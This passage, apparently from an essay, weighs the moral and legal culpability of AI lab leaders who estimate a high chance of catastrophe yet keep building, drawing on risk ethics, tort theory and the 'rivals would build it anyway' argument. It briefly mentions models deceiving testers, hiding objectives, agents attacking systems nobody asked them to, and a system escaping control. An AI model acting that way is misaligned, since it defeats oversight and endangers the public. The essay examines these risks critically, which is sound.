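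Their theory doesn't make the worrier a mass murderer. A 25 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to two billion expected deaths, but that doesn't make her as bad as someone who knowingly kills two billion. Simons explains why with an example from the legal scholar Leo Katz, in which a driver is rushing sick passengers to hospital. Knowingly running over one pedestrian to save five passengers is worse than taking a 20 percent chance of hitting one pedestrian to save one passenger, even though the ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is five to one in both cases.

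The worrier might also say that she hasn't imposed the 25 percent risk yet. Alexander and Ferzan hold people culpable only for risks they have let out of their control, so a gunman who has aimed but can still decide not to fire is not yet culpable for the risk of the shot. If the worrier thinks today's models are safe and the danger will come from a superintelligence her lab could still choose not to build, she has a partial defence. But Simons points out that a man carrying a loaded gun usually realizes he might drop it, which already makes him culpable for a smaller risk. A lab head who suspects she might pass the point of no return without noticing is in a similar position. Anthropic has warned investors that it might recognize a significant acceleration only afterwards, which suggests this worry is realistic.

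### The sceptic's advantage

It seems perverse to excuse the sceptic completely, because he does the same work with the same chance of killing the same people, and he may have thought about them less. If awareness of the risk alone counts, executives also have a reason not to read their own safety reports.

Alexander and Ferzan accept the result and test it on an example that Simons quotes. Sam and Ruth are giving a dinner party for people who can help their careers. They leave their small child in a bath that is still filling and go down to greet the guests, meaning to come straight back. They become absorbed in making a good impression and forget the child, "with tragic consequences". Alexander and Ferzan deny that the parents are culpable, because once they had forgotten, they could not make themselves remember. According to *A Comment on Alexander, Ferzan and Morse* (2009), they hold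 that even people whose lack of awareness is unreasonable are not culpable.

Simons thinks most people will take the example as a refutation. He would ask what someone with the parents' actual beliefs would have done with the attention and self-control that a community can fairly expect. *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* objects that people are often unaware of a risk because they earlier chose not to pay attention. George Fletcher, a legal theorist at Columbia University, also defends blaming people for risks they didn't notice (*The Fault of Not Knowing*).

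These replies make the sceptic's blame depend on how he came to believe that the chance is nil. If he studied the arguments, invited criticism and honestly concluded that his critics were wrong, he may be mistaken without being at fault. If he never looked, he resembles the parents. If he suspected something was wrong and avoided finding out because the answer might cost him money, he is worse than they are. Simons discusses a drug courier who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that his suitcase contains drugs but doesn't check, because he wants to stay in the gang and keep profiting from it. Simons considers him about as culpable as a courier who is 90 percent sure. Alexander and Ferzan could blame the sceptic who avoided finding out, since he was aware of a risk when he decided not to look, but they couldn't blame one who never thought of looking.

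An estimate of exactly zero for the chance of AI catastrophe is suspicious. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it is empty, but if somebody pointed it at his head and asked whether they could pull the trigger, he would reasonably say no. A belief can be firm enough for everyday purposes but not firm enough to risk a life on. Similarly, a sceptic may be entitled to ignore AI catastrophe when planning a pension, but needs much better grounds for ignoring it when deciding how to train a model.

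Even a careless sceptic probably deserves less blame than the worrier in this example. Alexander Greenberg, who works on criminal responsibility, argues that awareness of risk matters enough morally to separate recklessness from negligence. Unlike the sceptic, the worrier chose to go ahead while believing that doing so had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone.

This ranking depends on the two labs being identical, which means that the worrier takes only the precautions of someone who sees no danger. Real leaders who are worried usually do something about it, such as funding safety research or asking for regulation. If that makes their labs less dangerous, they may deserve less blame than a careless sceptic, even though they are more aware of the risk. Critics comparing AI leaders therefore have to look at what each has done about the risk as well as how large each says it is.

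### What the people at risk can complain of

Rights theories start with the people lab heads put in danger, rather than with how blameworthy the lab heads are. According to *Risk Ethics*, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights, which is a hard question to answer.

One answer is to permit imposing a risk of death below some threshold, perhaps one in 500,000. Against this, Smith asks us to suppose that someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is only one in 600,000, below the threshold, but nobody may do this for fun. Thomson suggested that it is wrong because the shooter intends to impose a risk. Smith replies that doing it to win a slice of toast from a third party would be almost as bad, although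 the shooter would then want only the toast.

Smith's own solution depends on how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so the stranger's death would need no special explanation. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, people would look for one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that we have a right against risks of harm that would need little special explanation, however improbable the harm is.

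At 25 percent, the chance is higher than in ordinary Russian roulette, so AI is an easy case for either approach. The sceptical forecasters' 0.38 percent is still far above one in 500,000. The approaches could give different answers if the true figure were one in a million. Someone who thinks no one knows how to control a superintelligence would say that losing control of one needs no more explanation than the bullet firing does, while someone who agrees with Marcus would say that extinction would require a long series of strange events.

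Both lab heads infringe the same rights, at least if the relevant risk is the one the evidence supports, which is how Smith prefers to understand probability. Similarly, a man who points a real gun at a stranger, thinking it is a toy, still endangers the stranger.

John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues that exposing people to risk can wrong them even if nothing happens to them, because it takes away safe options and so reduces their control over their own lives. People who live near a dangerous factory can sometimes move, but no one could avoid human extinction by moving.

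Strong enough reasons may still override a right against risk. Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. It is much less clear that AI development qualifies, because a few companies create the danger and decide how much of it to accept.

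### Fletcher's reservoir, aircraft and dogs

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, based an account of accident law on a similar idea of fair exchange. He argued that victims are entitled to compensation for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one that is greater than, or different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other about equally, so a pilot who collides with another has to pay only if he was negligent. A homeowner does nothing to endanger the aircraft overhead, so if one crashes into the house, the aircraft's owner has to pay even if everyone was careful, a rule lawyers call strict liability.

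Under this account, a defendant can be liable without having acted unreasonably. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to a dock during a violent storm. The court agreed that it would have been foolish to put to sea, but the ship's owners still had to pay $500 for the damage to the dock. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mine owner won, but Fletcher (who has no connection with the case) thinks he would have lost in textile country, where everyone had reservoirs.

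Applied to AI, this puts the worried lab head and the sceptical one in the same position towards the public, because both impose a risk that the public does not impose on them. A nurse in Nairobi may put others at some risk by driving to work, but she does nothing that could kill everyone at an AI company. The risks the two lab heads impose on each other are more alike, so neither would have much of a claim against the other.

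In Fletcher's account, the beliefs of people who impose a risk matter to whether they are excused. He separates the victim's right to compensation from the question of whether it is fair to make the person who caused the harm pay. Compulsion or unavoidable ignorance can excuse someone. In one case, a man sounded his horn to warn a tugboat in thick fog. The tugboat's captain mistook it for a signal he was expecting, steered towards it and ran aground. The man couldn't fairly have been expected to know about the signal, so he didn't have to pay. Some courts have also excused dog owners who had no reason to suspect that their vicious dogs were dangerous. Companies that use explosives can rarely plead ignorance, because they know the dangers of explosives.

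Like the company with explosives, a lab head who has publicly given a 25 percent chance of disaster can't say she didn't know about the risk. The victims' right comes from the nonreciprocal risk, not from her statement, but the statement removes an excuse that might have defeated their claim.

Her statement also weakens the sceptic's excuse. Ignorance excuses someone only if it was unavoidable, and because the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 extinction statement, no one in the industry can say they had no reason to look into the danger. The sceptic could still argue that it is unfair to expect him to believe a forecast that experts dispute. That is a better argument than ignorance, but he would have to show that he took the forecast seriously before rejecting it.

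A warning removes the excuse of ignorance only for the kind of harm it describes. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The company knew that explosives were dangerous but had no reason to expect this, and the court dismissed the farmer's claim. Someone who has warned about a superintelligence killing everyone might likewise have an excuse if her models caused an entirely different disaster. Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" covers more harms, so he would have this excuse in fewer cases.

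Compensation makes sense only for disasters that leave survivors, because extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. Fletcher denies that the right to equal security entitles victims to stop a risky activity or have anyone punished for it, and he treats compensation as a substitute for the security they have lost. A critic could extend his theory by arguing that where compensation is impossible, people should keep the security itself. This would turn a theory about who pays into a reason to stop the activity, which is much more than Fletcher set out to defend.

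Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the account altogether. He finds no compelling moral reason to care about reciprocity as such, and thinks it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. If he is right, this only slightly weakens the case against the lab heads, since they can stop and the public can't avoid the risk. The benefits are harder to assess, because the public might gain a great deal from advanced AI.

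### Sharing the danger

Unlike a factory owner who poisons a distant river, AI leaders share the risk they impose, since they and their families would die too if AI killed everyone. But sharing a risk isn't enough to make it fair. In Fletcher's account, the pilot of a falling aircraft is strictly liable for damage on the ground, even though he is in more danger than anyone below. The risk he imposes isn't reciprocal, because the people below don't endanger him.

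People who face the same danger can also have different amounts to gain. Suppose everyone would lose 100 if AI went wrong and gain 20 if it went well, and that the lab head would gain another 20 in money, power and fame. At a 25 percent chance of disaster, the gamble is worth

0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10

to an ordinary person, and

0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 100 = +5

to the lab head. She can sincerely regard the gamble as a good one for herself and her family when it is a bad one for almost everyone else. The numbers are invented, but the lab head's extra gain will push in the same direction whatever the true values are. Her children didn't choose the gamble either.

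Even without any extra gain, people differ in how much danger they will accept. Musk would like to be alive to see AI even if it turns out badly. Someone with that attitude is entitled to risk their own life, but not the lives of people who haven't consented.

Affection for the people at risk does little to excuse the person imposing the risk. Alexander and Ferzan describe Darla, who plays Russian roulette on Abe, a man she is very fond of. She may be devastated when he dies, but Simons agrees with them that her remorse doesn't clear her. Sharing the danger does change the meaning of the act, in Scanlon's sense. A lab head who had secretly arranged for her own family to survive would show contempt for everyone else, while one who expects to die with the rest shows something closer to overconfidence. People can reasonably blame the second less without accepting that she had any right to make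 the choice.

### Häggström's taxi

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives one of the fullest arguments that the leading AI companies are acting wrongly. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, begins by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. You would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the driver.

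He then compares the driver with Altman, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability of a catastrophe, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman had not asked permission. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People can probably build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, and perhaps soon. Such machines may have harmful goals unless someone solves the alignment problem.
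2. Some risks are too small to matter, but the present one is not. Häggström puts it well into double-digit percentages.
3. If others dispute that figure, the developers should have to show before release that the risk is small.
4. They can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, a capable model may deceive its testers, and giving testers access to a dangerous model is already a risk.
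5. The public has not given democratic consent.
6. The companies are therefore acting impermissibly.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has offered a number for the second step. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of extinction they would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2 percent because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who gives no number of his own, warns against applying Aaronson's to one product at a time. If every new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

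Häggström's taxi comparison is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that a 1 percent chance of death is too high for a benefit as trivial as five minutes. Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average. A 1 percent chance of death then shortens each person's expected life by about five months, and a 25 percent chance shortens it by ten years. By this arithmetic, an AI system that gave everyone an extra year of healthy life would be worth a 1 percent risk, but it would have to give them more than 13 extra years to be worth a 25 percent risk. The calculation leaves out consent and future generations, both of which would count against taking the risk. GPT-5 was never going to give everyone an extra year, but a superintelligence might, and Häggström would need to show that its benefits aren't worth the danger.

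OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, and no catastrophe followed. This is only weak evidence against him, because the world would survive a release with a 10 percent chance of ending it nine times out of ten. It does suggest that criticism should not focus on a single commercial release. The paper concentrates instead on the point at which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive.

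The third and fourth steps also need care. Requiring proof of safety is reasonable when the stakes are this high, and Hansson thinks it would be irrational to ignore early signs of danger until they amounted to scientific proof. But if no finite amount of testing can be enough, the requirement amounts to a ban. Häggström rejects individual consent for a similar reason, because giving every person a veto would stop any project that affects many people. To avoid a double standard, he has to rely on his estimate that the risk from AI is exceptionally high. Someone who puts it at one in a million could accept all his reasoning about tests and still think the ban unjustified. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, and an opponent would do best to attack those assumptions.

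Häggström's argument for impermissibility doesn't rely on the leaders' statements. He cites them only afterwards, when he asks why the companies carry on. He rejects as "untenable" the possibility that the leaders are unaware of the risk, citing their public warnings, including Altman's "lights out for all of us". He then suggests other motives, including commercial pressure and the belief that a rival would build the technology anyway, and insists that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it. If his argument works, leaders who doubt the risk should stop too, and a worried leader's own estimate adds only that she can't plead ignorance.

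## Does it help to say that someone else would build it anyway?

Häggström thinks the belief that a rival would build superintelligence anyway partly explains the labs' conduct but doesn't excuse it. The leaders offer it as a justification. If it is a good one, they aren't reckless, however high their estimates of catastrophe are, just as the driver with a bleeding passenger may be right to take the damaged bridge.

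### The builders' case

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will nearly as fast. He also thinks authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, and he doesn't see how anyone could persuade them not to. He would rather deny them advanced chips. That would give the democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to build more carefully.

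Eight months later Amodei called for a slowdown himself. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He still opposed a full stop, which he wrote would forfeit AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but he said that building it too fast "is reckless". So he agrees with his critics that some ways of developing AI are reckless, but denies that his own is.

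His second justification is that a careful builder makes everyone safer. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic's founding idea was that AI would be less dangerous overall with the company than without it. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and after a few such messages those companies usually take an interest in the practice. There is some evidence for this. When Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

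The third justification is AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so Amodei has a personal reason to think that people die when cures are delayed.

Some people go further and treat building AI as a moral imperative. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more extreme group, including Larry Page and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who think AI matters so much that human extinction would be an acceptable side effect. Sutton asked an audience to imagine that AIs kill us all, then said,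 "Is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He was questioning whether extinction would be bad, which isn't quite the same as saying that we must risk it. Neither claim can do much to justify the risk to people who would rather live.

The benefits are a better reason to build AI eventually than to build it quickly. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would one day prevent half of those deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.4 of a percentage point. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong.

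A lab can't treat all the danger as something that would have happened without it and still take credit for all the benefits. If rivals would build the technology anyway, they would probably deliver the cures too.

### Marginal risk

A p(doom) is usually a single number, but assessing the argument that a rival would build the technology anyway requires at least three. Suppose a lab's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if they take part, 27 percent if they quit and 2 percent if every lab stops.

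Marginal risk is the difference that one actor's conduct makes to the total risk, given what others would do. For this lab it is

25 − 27 = −2 percentage points,

so taking part makes the world safer. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the lab is preventing 160 million expected deaths. All the labs together, however, add

25 − 2 = 23 percentage points,

or 1.84 billion expected deaths.

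To see how both can be true, imagine four labs that differ in how careful they are. If only lab A were building, the chance of catastrophe would be 19 percent. For B alone it would be 23 percent, for C 27 and for D 31. When several labs are building, the chance is the average of their figures. Suppose the labs quit one at a time, starting with the most careful.

| Labs still building | Chance of catastrophe |
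|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 25% |
| B, C and D | 27% |
| C and D | 29% |
| D | 31% |
| None | 2% |

Each departure adds two points until D leaves, which removes 29. Lab A is right that quitting alone would make things worse, and its critics are right that the labs are jointly doing something terrible. Both can be right because A's leaders are asking what A should do if the others carry on, while the critics are asking what the labs should do together.

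The example assumes that A's presence doesn't make the others speed up. Amodei admits that it might, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If competition from A added three points to the total risk, A's marginal risk would be +1 instead of −2, and its justification would fail. A leader's 25 percent estimate doesn't show whether this is happening, because the figure is the same either way.

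A two-point difference between two guesses is also a weak justification when nobody can defend either guess to within ten points. A defender can answer that comparisons are often easier than absolute estimates. I may have no idea how likely I am to crash today but still know that a seat belt makes me safer. That answer is fair if the lab can explain how its involvement lowers the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

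There is another gap in A's reasoning. Quitting "alone" assumes that nobody follows. Let *q* be the chance that A's stopping leads all the others to stop, and suppose that otherwise they all carry on. Stopping then gives a total risk of 2*q* + 27(1 − *q*), which is lower than 25 when

*q* > 2/25 = 8 percent.

So A's leaders need to believe both that stopping alone would raise the risk and that the chance of everyone following is below 8 percent. If A could resume when not everyone followed, and its pause had raised the risk by only half a point, the threshold would fall to about 2 percent.

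In January 2026, a leader could have credibly said that the chance was lower than that. That claim became harder to defend on 12 September, when the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But endorsing a slower pace is much less than stopping, and the 2 percent in the example requires Chinese labs to stop as well.

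### A chemist, some bandits and two gunmen

Philosophers debated the "someone else would do it" argument long before AI labs existed. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue without him, and that if he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously.

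If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this was wrong, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what others do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and he can't be expected to drop it whenever someone else's plans make it inconvenient.

This gives a worried lab head a reason to refuse, but probably not an overriding one. In a companion case, a captain will kill 20 prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other 19. Williams conceded that Jim should probably shoot. If staying in the race prevents 160 million expected deaths, a leader who quits to avoid doing harm personally looks self-indulgent.

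But George is a poor model for the leading labs. The argument for his taking the job is that he would do it less well than his rival, so he would lose his excuse if he became the laboratory's most productive chemist. Anthropic is winning the AI race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei says his strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull the others upward more strongly, but he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could fall back somewhat and keep part of the benefit.

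Jonathan Glover challenged this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, and the harm he does is obvious. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody would notice the loss of one bean. Glover thought this excuse absurd and held each bandit responsible for a share of the hunger.

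The bandit example counts against a lab that says its contribution is too small to matter, but not against lab A, which says it is reducing the overall risk. Glover was more sympathetic to people when someone else really would take their place, but he wanted them to count indirect effects too, such as encouraging others to join in. For an AI lab, these effects may be larger than the direct one, since every well-funded entrant gives the others another reason to hurry.

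In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two gunmen who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Neither gunman made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes nothing worse by itself. The labs fit this description on the example's figures, because the risk would fall from 25 to 2 percent if they all stopped.

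Lab A can still distinguish itself from the gunmen. It is more like a man who joins a firing squad because he is a slightly worse shot than the soldier who would replace him. The prisoner has some reason to prefer him to that soldier. But his bad aim would be a weak excuse if the squad could agree not to fire and he had never suggested it.

### Who started the race

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly to beat Google, which had bought DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. The founders of each lab after DeepMind could point to existing labs as proof that the technology was inevitable, and their own lab then gave later founders another example to cite.

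Yudkowsky and Soares object that AI researchers now cite China, but said something different when OpenAI began. They are right that the appeal to China is newer, but Altman was already telling Musk in 2015 that AI was almost impossible to stop. The argument has been much the same throughout, with a different rival.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained what is wrong with some arguments of this kind. A kidnapper tells a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that they won't get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A family friend could offer the same argument as good advice. It is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because the kidnapper is the one keeping the child from them. A journalist who says that the AI labs won't stop is in the friend's position. But a lab that says the others won't stop is itself one of the labs its rivals are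 talking about when they say the same thing.

Amodei has some responsibility for the formula for building powerful AI, as well as for the race to build it. He writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document the "scaling laws", the finding that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. Those laws are a large part of why he can now call the formula simple.

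The builders can reasonably reply that someone else would probably have found the scaling laws soon afterwards, and that past mistakes don't settle what a person should do now. If someone helped create a danger and is the best equipped to reduce it, they should work on reducing it rather than leave out of shame, though they still owe amends to the people harmed.

To judge him fairly, we also need to know what the risk would be today if lab A had never existed. Suppose it would be 20 percent, because there would have been less of a race. Then founding the lab raised the risk from 20 to 25 percent, even though closing it now would raise it to 27. Amodei's claim that Anthropic reduces the risk compared with not existing is about the effect of founding the lab, and it is harder to defend than the claim that Anthropic shouldn't close.

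### Who judges which lab is careful

In the four-lab example, the total risk falls if C leaves (to about 24.3 percent) or if D leaves (to 23 percent). If all four leaders say the world is safer with them in it, C and D are wrong, but they may be sincere, since founders rarely expect to do worse than everyone else.

Leaders also have a financial interest in the answer, which creates a conflict of interest even if they are sincere. Quartz describes Amodei as warning about a gold rush that he is helping to lead, while presenting Anthropic as the only company that voices its worries publicly. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he doesn't think the AI industry should police itself.

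Amodei partly agrees. He has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, are meant to help with this. They could find out whether a lab follows its own safety rules, but not whether the world would be safer if the lab closed, which nobody independent currently has the job of answering.

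### What the people at risk could accept

If lab A tells the nurse in Nairobi that its work lowers her risk from 27 to 25 percent, she has a reason to want that work to continue. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a comparison with bridges, where engineers aim to keep the risk below one in 100,000 over fifty years, and 25 percent is still 25,000 times that. She would surely ask why the labs don't all stop, which would bring her risk down to 2 percent. Lab A can only answer that it doesn't control the others. Whether she should accept that answer depends on how hard lab A has tried to get them to stop.

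Some builders would reply that stopping isn't safe either. An anonymous commenter under *On extinction risk over time and AI* describes the hope that success with advanced AI would bring lasting safety, and says that if a single lab stops, other labs will likely build it instead. But the same commenter thinks the risk of literal extinction from other threats is tiny for decades to come, which would leave plenty of time to coordinate a pause. The post itself allows a second exception, for a future worse than extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship of the kind George Orwell described.

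Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI is a milder version of that exception. The nurse might share his fear, but she might also fear an American company with the same power. If the justification depends on who wins, people other than the likely winners need to agree to it too.

### What good faith would look like

A lab that justifies its work by saying a joint slowdown is impossible should be trying to make one possible. Amodei's record on this has improved. In January he couldn't see how to convince authoritarian states to stop, but in September he proposed negotiating with them, using Cold War limits on missiles as a model. He also wrote, ABC News reports, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, fear of China can't justify going extremely fast.

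Supporting binding limits is better evidence than asking for voluntary ones, because a binding limit removes the excuse that rivals would ignore it. In November, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. But Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, says that Anthropic had used its preference for "surgical" rules against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Mowshowitz considered surgical already. Anthropic eventually said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who accuses the industry of reversing the burden of proof by demanding definitive evidence that a project will destroy the world before changing course.

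Supporting a law requires little of a company while the law is far off. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. What a company does in the meantime is therefore more revealing. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off some of its training. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

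The gap is consistent with the argument about rivals, since a long wait hurts a company more if nobody else has to wait. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so the announcement is only weak evidence of sincerity.

Amodei also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't specify what evidence would change his mind, or who outside the company could say that it was time to stop. It is also hard to take at face value because in February 2026, as The Next Web notes, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models.

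People worried about AI disagree about how much more to ask of companies. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) rejects what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that a safety-minded company must stop whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause, but as a fallback he wants the safety-minded companies to get ahead, stop when they are close to superintelligence, and "burn the lead" on safety research until a less careful rival is about to overtake them. This is the most detailed version of the careful-builder defence, and it requires the careful builder to give up its lead when that lead is most valuable.

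Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander is attacking a weak version of the proposal. Irving wants a lab to stop its frontier training first, move its researchers to safety and product work, and resume if nobody follows. The 2 percent threshold applies to this version. Irving argues that a promise to stop only if others do may be harder to keep, even though it sounds easier to give, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies tend not to do.

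The same idea can work between countries. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown at home wouldn't be enough.

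Amodei could reply that a pause might hand China the lead before anyone knew whether the talks had worked. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks the industry's competing incentives could make even a slowdown unlikely. These are reasons to set a deadline and conditions for the pause, but they don't excuse a lab from saying what its conditions are. A lab could announce, for example, that it will stop training larger models for six months if four named rivals do the same, with outside evaluators checking all five. If the rivals refused, the lab's claim that it can't stop alone would be much more believable.

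### Researchers who stay and researchers who leave

A worried researcher at OpenAI can argue, as the leaders do, that if he or she quit, someone else would take the job, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the researcher also earns a six- or seven-figure salary. They don't think this is the main reason people stay, but it gives researchers, like the leaders, a personal stake in accepting the argument.

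The strength of the argument depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, is in much the same position as George. If an equally good replacement is available, staying adds almost no danger, but it doesn't prevent any either. The researcher can then claim only that staying makes no difference, which was the bandits' excuse. But the researcher is still taking part, just as a getaway driver is helping with a bank robbery even if a dozen other people would have driven the car.

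Hubinger has a better defence, because he works on making models safe. If his replacement would be less able or less worried, his leaving might raise the risk. Alexander denies that worried employees have a general duty to quit, and he wants good safety teams in place for when a company gives up its lead over competitors to work on safety. By staying, Hubinger could also tell the public with authority that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. But safety work can help a lab release stronger models sooner, and a respected safety team may make the lab look more responsible than it is. His defence would be weak if he came to think that Anthropic would never slow down when it mattered.

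The Next Web treats the two men as having answered the same question differently. In its account, Coxon decided that the argument about rivals was no longer a good enough reason to keep working, and Hubinger decided that it still was. Both could be right, since Coxon was working on capabilities and Hubinger on safety.

Resigning can influence other people as well as remove one worker. The heads of the biggest labs backed a slowdown within a week of Coxon's resignation. ABC News mentions the order of events, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, so Coxon may have had little to do with it. If he did help, it was the kind of indirect effect Glover wanted people to count. A tenth resignation would get less attention than the first, and leaving doesn't undo three years of work on the models.

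Researchers also have power as a group that none of them has alone. The 1,100 employees who signed the July letter about pacing AI could each promise to stop capabilities work if 1,000 of the others made the same promise. They would give up little unless enough colleagues joined, and by then the labs would struggle to replace them all. If a researcher gives a high estimate of catastrophe, works on making models more capable and would refuse even that promise, they can't blame the race alone.

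## Would the stated beliefs meet the law's tests for knowledge or recklessness?

Conduct can be reckless in the everyday sense without being a crime, because a prosecutor has to prove every element of a particular offence, and homicide requires a death. Suppose a lab head sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and keeps training larger models. A few years later, one of her company's systems escapes its operators' control and kills a million people, but the courts still function. Her estimate would help a prosecutor prove some elements of the likely charges but would hardly help with others.

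### Knowledge

A leader's 25 percent estimate is far too low to show that she knew people would die, because section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* requires practical certainty. English judges similarly require "virtual certainty" before a jury may find that a killer intended a death he foresaw.

The Code's lower threshold for knowing an existing fact, awareness of a "high probability" that it exists, could apply to facts about her models. If her safety team reported that a model had very probably learned to hide its objectives, and she cancelled the tests that would have confirmed it, a jury could find that she knew it had. But the threshold doesn't cover a catastrophe years away, which is a result rather than an existing fact, and 25 percent would hardly count as a high probability.

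The leaders' figures describe how AI turns out overall, so critics can't add them up across models to reach practical certainty, as they could with the risks from a manufacturer's million cars. Doing so would count the same danger many times. If each new model instead carried a separate 25 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster after *n* models would be 1 − 0.75^*n*, which passes 99 percent at the 17th model. At 10 percent per model, it passes 99 percent at the 44th.

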